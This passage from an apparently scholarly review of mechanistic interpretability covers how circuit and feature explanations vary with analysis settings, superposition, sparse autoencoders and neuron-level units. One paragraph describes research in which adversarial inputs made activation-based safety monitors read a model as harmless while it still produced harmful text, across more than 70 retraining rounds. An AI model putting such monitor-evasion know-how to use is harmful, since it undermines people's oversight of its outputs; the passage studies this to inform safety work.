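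The choice between the two interpretations in this study was settled on grounds of proportionality. Which of the 75 circuits is used makes little difference to whether the model copies the right token, so an explanation of copying that names every connection in one circuit includes unnecessary detail. The right level of detail depends on what is being explained, however. The researchers did find one real effect of frequency, which was that in all five models the prediction settled later for rare tokens than for common ones. An explanation of when the answer emerges would therefore have to mention frequency.

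### How analysis settings change the claim

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) asks whether two competent analysts would give the same account of one model. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. A circuit is useful for this purpose only if a second analyst using the same tool would reach a compatible account.

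Mahale analyzed indirect object identification in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices: the method for scoring connections, the type of ablation, the kind of corrupted sentence, the metric for judging a circuit, the cutoff for accepting one, the prompt format, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cutoff. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a claim about whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

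Two randomly chosen settings led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was that the model relies on a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of all claims), followed by the claim that it relies on a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

Dropping the size of the circuit from the claim leaves only three categories and reduces disagreement to 57.3%. This may seem to show that coarse claims are more reliable, but merging categories can only turn disagreements into agreements, never the reverse. With a single category, agreement would be perfect and the claim would be empty. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the categories, the chance that two settings disagree is very nearly

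1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

For the three layer categories, this is 1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) = 0.573. The chance is highest, at 1 − 1/k, when all k categories are equally common, and a fair comparison has to account for that maximum.

| What the claim mentions | Categories | Pairs that disagree | Ceiling | Disagreement as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 86% |
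| Layers and size | 9 | 73.2% | 88.9% | 82% |
| Layers, size and part of the input | 12 | 76.8% | 91.7% | 84% |

The coarsest claim is slightly less stable than the others relative to its ceiling, so the drop from 73.2% to 57.3% is not a reason to prefer it.

Mahale regards the two most common claims as contradictory because one attributes the behavior to the early layers and the other to the late layers. Part of the conflict comes from circuit size. By Mahale's counts, 84% of the distributed circuits lie mainly in the early layers and 74% of the sparse ones mainly in the late layers. A circuit of ten connections may capture only the last steps before the output, while one of 10,000 also includes much of the earlier computation. Wang and colleagues' account of the same task includes both early and late heads, so if each claim can name only one region, partial descriptions of the same process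 will appear to conflict. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the discovered circuits carry information. But 27.1% is still a large disagreement about where the computation happens, and size cannot explain it.

Agreeing on one setting in advance would not solve the problem. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, only lowered the figure from 73.2% to 59.4%, and fixing the seed hardly changed it.

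Circuits also depend on arbitrary choices. The numbering of attention heads within a layer has no meaning, but ACDC has to consider them in some order. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied that order for the same task in GPT-2. Together, the resulting circuits contained 608 different connections, of which only 174 appeared in every circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two popular ways of scoring components in larger models and found that the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

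Mahale's test checks whether a claim is stable when the analyst's methods change, whereas stability in Woodward's sense concerns changes in the system's circumstances. A claim that fails the test is too unreliable to compare with rivals on Woodward's criteria. The test can therefore be used to reject claims, but not to identify a better one.

### Interchangeable or unrelated circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that different circuits carry out the same computation. Mahale considered whether this was true of GPT-2 as well and concluded that it was not. For each pair of circuits, Mahale checked whether both got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.015:

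kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale takes this to mean that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated, which is a stronger claim than kappa supports. Suppose two circuits are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. A low kappa shows that the circuits don't fail on the same examples, but they could still work the same way when they succeed.

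Many of Mahale's circuits also barely work. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, and about a third of the circuits had only ten connections. If the test is a choice between two names, 51% is close to chance, and two circuits performing at chance will naturally have a kappa near zero. These circuits passed the cutoff largely because one metric, comprehensiveness, accepted nearly every circuit. It accounts for 52% of the circuits that passed. Comprehensiveness usually measures how much performance falls without the circuit, so a circuit can pass without being able to do the task alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, chose a threshold that kept circuits accurate. In the four larger models, every circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

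The prompts may also have differed, because Mahale's seed determines which prompts each analysis uses and Mahale does not state whether circuits from different seeds were tested on the same ones. If they were not, roughly four in five comparisons were between answers to unrelated questions, which would push kappa toward zero however the circuits behave.

The copying experiment hints that this can happen. Kappa was near zero for pairs of circuits from the same band but between 0.15 and 0.27 for pairs from different bands. It would be strange if circuits for the same kind of token had less in common, so a likely explanation is mismatched prompts. Two circuits for the same band always came from different samples, and each sample had its own test prompts. In any case, this same study found circuits to be interchangeable, so a kappa near zero cannot by itself show that Mahale's circuits are not.

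The two studies also differ in task and in what they varied. Copying a sequence has one well-known mechanism, while the circuit for indirect object identification has several parts that do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method, including the type of ablation. Different methods select circuits by different standards, so there is less reason to expect those circuits to behave alike.

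Chen and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because they studied Mahale's task in GPT-2. They trained a program to select connections, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing any it had already selected. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Half of Mahale's pairs overlapped by 4% or less. Yet both of Chen and colleagues' circuits preferred the right name on every test example, so low overlap does not imply different behavior on this task.

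It is less clear that GPT-2 uses both circuits when it runs normally, although Chen and colleagues believe it does. They tested each circuit with every other connection set to zero. A search through 32,000 connections might find a circuit that works in isolation but plays no such role in the intact model. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy on the task fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either those 96 are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit stops working when the rest of the model is active.

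Their smallest circuit illustrates the risk. It has three connections, running from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value weights of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, it scores the right name higher than the wrong one 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, meaning it lowers the score of "Mary" in the full model. In the isolated circuit, nothing reaches the head's query and key weights, so it should attend equally to every token so far. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of the names it attends to would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If the circuit works this way, it reaches the right answer by a method the head does not use in the full model.

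To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to vary both the inputs and the analysis settings on one task, keep only circuits that perform nearly as well as the model, and test them all on identical prompts. Accurate circuits make too few mistakes for a comparison of mistakes to reveal much, so researchers should instead compare the size of Mary's lead on each prompt. They should also remove the circuits from the intact model, first one at a time and then together. If the model has several independent routes, removing one should do little damage and removing all of them should do a lot. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that only targeted ablation of several circuits would show that the variety lies in the model and not just in the search. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160m, which the copying study also used, but the two studies would still differ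 in task and test.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers who find that a group of neurons changes a model's answer usually test the group as a whole. For example, the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what such demonstrations leave open. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

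One experiment used questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that had the largest effect when set to zero. Zeroing all of them reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of any subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The pattern held when Yavuz reworded the questions, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

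The group scores very well on these measures, but it can't explain why the model chose Paris rather than Stockholm. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other questions, the lead barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activity whichever country the question was about, with a typical deviation of 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The model needs this nearly constant signal to answer confidently, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about the particular question.

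These neurons hardly vary, so checking for specificity, in the sense of fine-grained influence, revealed the problem. Checking for stability would have led to the wrong conclusion, because deleting a signal that is the same for every question has a very stable effect.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activity they have when the model answers only the first step. In three small models from different families, this made the intermediate answer more probable than the correct one on 28 of 32 questions, while changing random neurons never did. A few neurons were often enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest effective subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another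 and eight in the third. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These subsets may not be backups for each other, since simply adding up the effects of individual neurons can produce the same result. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 and six neurons each reduce the lead by 0.75 when patched. Any three of them reduce it by 2.25, so the six neurons contain two separate trios that each change the answer. If the lead were 4, changing the answer would require all six. The measurements fit this explanation. A sum of individual effects, scaled down by about a fifth, predicted the effects of subsets well. Separate effective subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves caution.

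No criterion favors one trio of neurons over the other, but the two are rival explanations only if the question is which answer the model ranks highest. If the question is how large that answer's lead is, all six neurons contribute and a full explanation includes them all. True backups, such as those for GPT-2's name mover heads, are different because their effects aren't additive.

The second group of neurons was also more specific to its question than the capital-city neurons. Patching them reduced the lead by 152% to 189% in the three models (more than 100% means the answer changed), but by only 9% to 18% on other questions. But inserting activity from an unrelated two-step question still reduced the lead by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

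### Whole components or single neurons

Li and Subramani compared the two grains directly on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of units, first among attention heads and whole MLPs, then among single MLP neurons. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of its examples.

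They measured consistency as the share of each example's units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit and when they removed the circuits of other tasks. These figures come from the two scoring methods they used:

| Unit | Consistency across examples | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
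|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were stable across examples, but removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks nearly as much as its own. Circuits of neurons mostly damaged their own task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The choice of grain therefore depends on whether the criterion is stability, which favors components, or one-to-one specificity, which favors neurons. In a preliminary test on one model, learned features gave results close to those for neurons.

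Large components may be consistent across examples partly because of their size. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and it counts as the same component in two examples even if different neurons inside it are involved. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Most tasks probably need these layers, so we learn little about how the model performs any one task by finding them in its circuit.

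Indirect object identification was an exception to the pattern for neurons, because removing its circuit of neurons did not change accuracy on the task. Consistency was also low for this circuit, so the neurons that recur may not be the ones that matter. Neither grain is therefore better for every task, even if specificity is the only criterion.

### Does multiple realizability limit mechanistic explanation?

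*Management of Substrate-sensitive ai capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, criticizes the idea that people can make AI systems safe by breaking them into causal parts and predicting their behavior from the parts. It cites self-repair as evidence that a network can produce the same behavior by different routes. It also cites 2024 experiments in which Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect harmful output. They found inputs that made the activity look harmless while the model still produced harmful text. Each time they retrained the monitor to catch the latest attack, they found another that evaded it, and they repeated this more than 70 times. The series describes this as multiple realizability and infers that the mechanistic approach has broad limits in safety work.

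The objection combines variety within one network with variety across models and versions. Backup parts within a network don't prevent us from explaining it, because they are part of its mechanism. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by the ordinary method of removing parts and tracing what took over, and they included these backups in their circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal explanations of a particular model. On that definition, an explanation of one model isn't false just because another model or a later version might do the same task differently.

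The number of realizations a behavior has also depends on how precisely someone describes it. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* gives the example of a corkscrew, which people can make from many materials and in many designs, though there are far fewer ways to make a plastic one of a particular shape. Chen and colleagues' experiments show the same thing in GPT-2. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%, but when they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, every pair overlapped by at least 34%. So a researcher who finds too many explanations may be able to reduce their number by asking a more precise question.

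The task also limits which circuits can perform it. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that Putnam's bet on widespread multiple realization looks much less favorable once we recognize how much a function constrains what can carry it out. The copying experiment fits this view. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. In Pythia-1b, every induction head had connections in the set shared by all five conditions. The circuits varied mostly in less important connections.

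Multiple realization at one level can coexist with a good mechanism at another, as Williams and colleagues' pluralism about levels implies. If dozens of sets of connections implement one copying procedure, the procedure is still a sequence of causal steps. But treating it as one requires evidence of conditional irrelevance, which the existence of several realizers does not establish by itself. The transfer tests on Pythia provide evidence of conditional irrelevance, and Mahale's kappa does not provide evidence against it.

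The objection still applies to prediction, because a correct explanation of how a model produces harmful text today may not cover how it would do so after further training or under attack. In philosophical terms, such an explanation can be true and proportional but not stable across the circumstances that matter for safety. A monitor that looks for one pattern of activity will miss the others. The experiments on copying, names and riddles varied words, settings and subsets of neurons, but none let an adversary search for another mechanism that produces the same behavior. Even the circuits that transferred well have therefore not been tested under the conditions a safety monitor would face.

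## Neurons, learned features and directions as units

Most circuits that researchers have found in language models consist of attention heads, MLPs or neurons. These are parts of the transformer's design, but the model's computation may divide into different units. Starting in 2023, many researchers trained a second network to look for better ones, but in late 2026 several argued that single neurons are good units after all.

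### Superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120° apart:

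A = (1, 0)  
B = (−0.5, 0.87)  
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two neurons' activity by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. When only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes these false readings. When A and B are both present, their readings are only 0.5 each. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this from when none are present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

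Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, since the first becomes more active for A and less active for B and C, and the second becomes more active for B and less active for C. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other causes, such as features whose directions are at right angles to one another but don't line up with individual neurons. If two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both superposition and single-purpose neurons in language models. In toy models, common or important features tend to get their own neurons, while rarer ones share.

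### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network uses superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from its activity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It takes a vector of activity x and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a list f with one number for each entry in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder, which has a fixed direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by the entry's number in f and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes

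loss = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

The first term measures the error in the approximation, and S(f) is a penalty that grows as more entries become active. The researcher chooses λ, which determines how much error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser description. A variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps the k largest numbers in f. After training, researchers label each entry by looking at the text that activates it.

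An SAE's training loss depends only on the model's activity, not on how the model later uses it. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a trained SAE as evidence that a sparse set of directions can reconstruct the activity, but not that the set is unique.

The researcher also chooses the number of entries, which sets the grain. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. The average number of active entries stayed between 35 and 44, while the error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so these figures don't single out one size as the right one.

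As a dictionary grows, several narrower entries often replace a broad one, a process researchers call **feature splitting**. In a 2023 example, a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes text. The broad entry may be enough to explain why a model continues with more base64 rather than English, but explaining why it continues with a digit may require the narrower ones. Proportionality can therefore favor different dictionary sizes for different questions about the same network.

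### Features that break into other features

Larger dictionaries add new entries as well as splitting existing ones. Leask and colleagues compared entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match (0.7 or higher) among the 768 entries of a smaller one. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its approximation, so it was missing information as well as describing some things too coarsely.

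Large dictionaries can also merge features that the network keeps separate. Suppose a text is in one of three languages and is a recipe, a letter or a contract. A dictionary with six entries, one for each language and one for each document type, needs two active entries per text. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "German recipe", needs only one. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary, even if the network handles language and document type separately. Someone explaining why the model answers in German would have to cite three entries that all include irrelevant detail about the document type.

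To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. This SAE represented each direction using about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of the parts, picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

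This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain related and overlapping entries, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents Einstein. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions and, like the first, was trained to favor sparse descriptions. To test whether the model uses the parts, an experimenter could remove the "German" part and check whether the model makes mistakes about Einstein's nationality but not about his physics.

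Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead adds a training penalty for entries that a second dictionary can rebuild from a few parts, which makes the resulting entries harder to break down. So whether a researcher finds an "Einstein" feature or its parts depends partly on the training penalties.

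### Dictionaries trained from different starting points

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features if their weights start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result.

In a larger test, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

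Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of features was stable, although automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking whether features reappear can therefore reveal a problem that isn't apparent from their descriptions.

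Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are not just noise. Two SAEs may divide the same subspace, a set of directions and all their combinations, in different ways, just as two surveyors can measure positions in the same room along different axes. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. The researchers then built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

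The artificial data show that a shared subspace can cause this kind of instability, although the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. Hu and colleagues cite the result as a case where the stable unit may be larger than an individual feature. However, by the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features span about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. An explanation that cites a region of more than 450 dimensions is reproducible but gives little insight into why the model produced a particular word.

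The type of SAE also affects how many features are stable, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer show:

| Type of SAE | Entries active at once | Variation in activity explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
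| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The network is identical in every row, so the differences come from the tool. The most reproducible SAE also gives the least accurate approximation, which makes it hard to choose one on stability alone.

Lim and colleagues found an even larger effect in Pythia-70m. When they raised the number of active entries from 64 to 256, the stable share fell from 64% to 3%. Most entries were almost never active at the 256 setting, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. They also found that stability could be predicted from a single training run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a score based on six measurements from that run ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most predictive measurement was how close a feature's direction was to its nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Features with closer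 neighbors were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

A feature that reappears in every run can still be an artifact of the training objective, which all the runs share. If the sparsity penalty favors a single "German recipe" feature over separate features for German and recipes, it may do so in every run.

### The return to neurons

SAEs also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text when an SAE's approximation replaces the activity at one layer. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on SAE features may therefore leave out much of what makes the original model predict well. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model.

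Earlier comparisons had nevertheless favored SAEs, because circuits made of learned features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced this difference to two choices of method. Earlier studies had used an MLP's outputs instead of its hidden activations. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives those units a special role that the outputs lack. The earlier studies had also used a noisier way of estimating how much each unit contributes.

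Arora and colleagues tested both changes on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the verb must match a singular or plural subject. Using the middle numbers made circuits about 100 times smaller. With the better estimates as well, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Because they ablated neurons by replacing their activity with its average, they would have missed any neuron with the same activity on every sentence, like those Yavuz found for capital cities.

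In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues more broadly that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the model with newer design features, keeping its size and data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things.

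Cammarata also examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two jobs.

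A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), took more systematic measurements in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in these MLPs to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, which is easier than distinguishing them from closely related text. In a harder test, activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

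The sparsity result may not hold as strongly for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A complete explanation of one prediction could therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear description.

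The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one reason to interpret models is to anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations, so the evidence that it is stable covers only some of the situations that matter.

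### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. A researcher can therefore describe the neuron by the text that activates it or by the vector it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that these descriptions can differ. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it raises the score of "John".

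In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Describing a neuron by its effect fits proportionality because it groups inputs that make the same difference to the output. But this description doesn't explain why the neuron was active, so someone asking why the model represented John would still need a description of the neuron's inputs.

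Researchers may disagree partly because they study different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs' neurons. The residual stream has to compress more because, in GPT-2 small, its 768 dimensions carry the output of nearly 37,000 neurons as well as the attention heads. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers could use neurons to describe what an MLP computes but might still need learned directions to describe what the residual stream carries.

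Linsefors also cites evidence from **weight decomposition**, a 2025 alternative to SAEs. It breaks each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts that each read one direction and write one direction. Training looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Because the parts come from the weights, they describe what the network does to its activity as well as what the activity contains. Using one such method, VPD, researchers found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition would suggest more. But the training rewards using few parts, so this count may also depend on the method.

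### Testing whether a unit controls one thing

To test specificity in the one-to-one sense, researchers check whether changing a unit alters one property and leaves others alone. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark for this in 2024. An intervention might, for example, try to change the country that a model associates with Paris without changing the language or the continent. The best method was a version of distributed alignment search that trains directions both to change the target property and to preserve the others. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues reached a similar result with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Trained directions isolated variables best, while SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the model's activity.

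Simple methods also did well on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that tests methods for detecting a concept in a model's activity and for steering the model toward it. Prompting worked best for steering, and simple methods that use labeled examples were among the best at detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Arora and colleagues likewise note that methods that use labeled examples often outperform SAEs.

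Trained directions score higher on these benchmarks partly because they are trained on what the benchmarks measure. An SAE is trained without information about which concepts, such as "country", will be tested. Some of the trained directions may also be parasite features like those Sutter and colleagues found, which control an output although the model does not use them.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a further reason for caution. The hypothesis says that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that adding more of that direction makes the concept stronger. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a direction added to a model's activity, to produce a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward one task but steered toward an unrelated one when added together.

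Such a vector has many distinguishable effects but is not specific to any one of them. A researcher can predict what it will do only by knowing its strength and what else is present. Testing a direction at one strength is therefore not enough to establish what it means. Directions in normal use may be less erratic, since Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks, selecting them by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received further training. Selecting the neurons required no labels, which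 helps when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

### Comparing the units

No unit does best on all three criteria. SAEs have an advantage in proportionality because a researcher can choose a dictionary size to fit the question, while a neuron's grain depends on how the network was built and trained. In Cammarata's larger image models, a question about cars in general would involve a group of neurons, and the smaller models may have no single neuron that represents a particular kind of car.

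Neurons are more stable than learned features when different researchers study the same network, because the researchers will find the same neurons but may train different feature dictionaries. Neurons lose this advantage when the input changes. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, and features seemed to do no better. Trained directions score best for specificity, but only for properties that someone has already labeled.

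A researcher can test whether a result reflects the network or the tool by changing one and keeping the other fixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights but kept the SAE's settings, most stable features disappeared, so those features depend on what GPT-2 learned. The exact list of features also depends on the tool, because the share of stable features ranged from 50% to 81% when they used different types of SAE on the same GPT-2.

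Researchers who use neurons as units do not need to train a dictionary, but they still have to decide how much weak activity to ignore and whether to describe a neuron by its inputs or its effects. They can check these choices by using the description to predict how changing the neuron will affect the original model, on inputs they did not use to write the description. The same test works for features and directions, provided that researchers edit the model's own activity instead of replacing it with an SAE's approximation.

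## Two behaviors with rival explanations

Language models can add small numbers, and some become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Several groups have tried to explain each behavior in terms of neurons, directions, pathways or training data. For each explanation, we can ask what it explains, which interventions change the behavior, how widely those interventions work, and what else they disrupt.

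### Three accounts of 36 + 59

GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 treat every number up to a few hundred as a single token. When one of these models reads "36 + 59 =", it has to produce 95 in one step, so it can't write down the last digit and carry a one.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 do arithmetic. They replaced the activity of model components with activity from other problems and found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for any one operation.

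Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers from 90 to 100, another those of odd numbers, and another those of multiples of 5. Only 95 is in all three groups. The researchers call this a **bag of heuristics**, because the rules are narrow and work in no particular order. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

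Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Each problem depends on several rules, so the model can often still solve it without one of them. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

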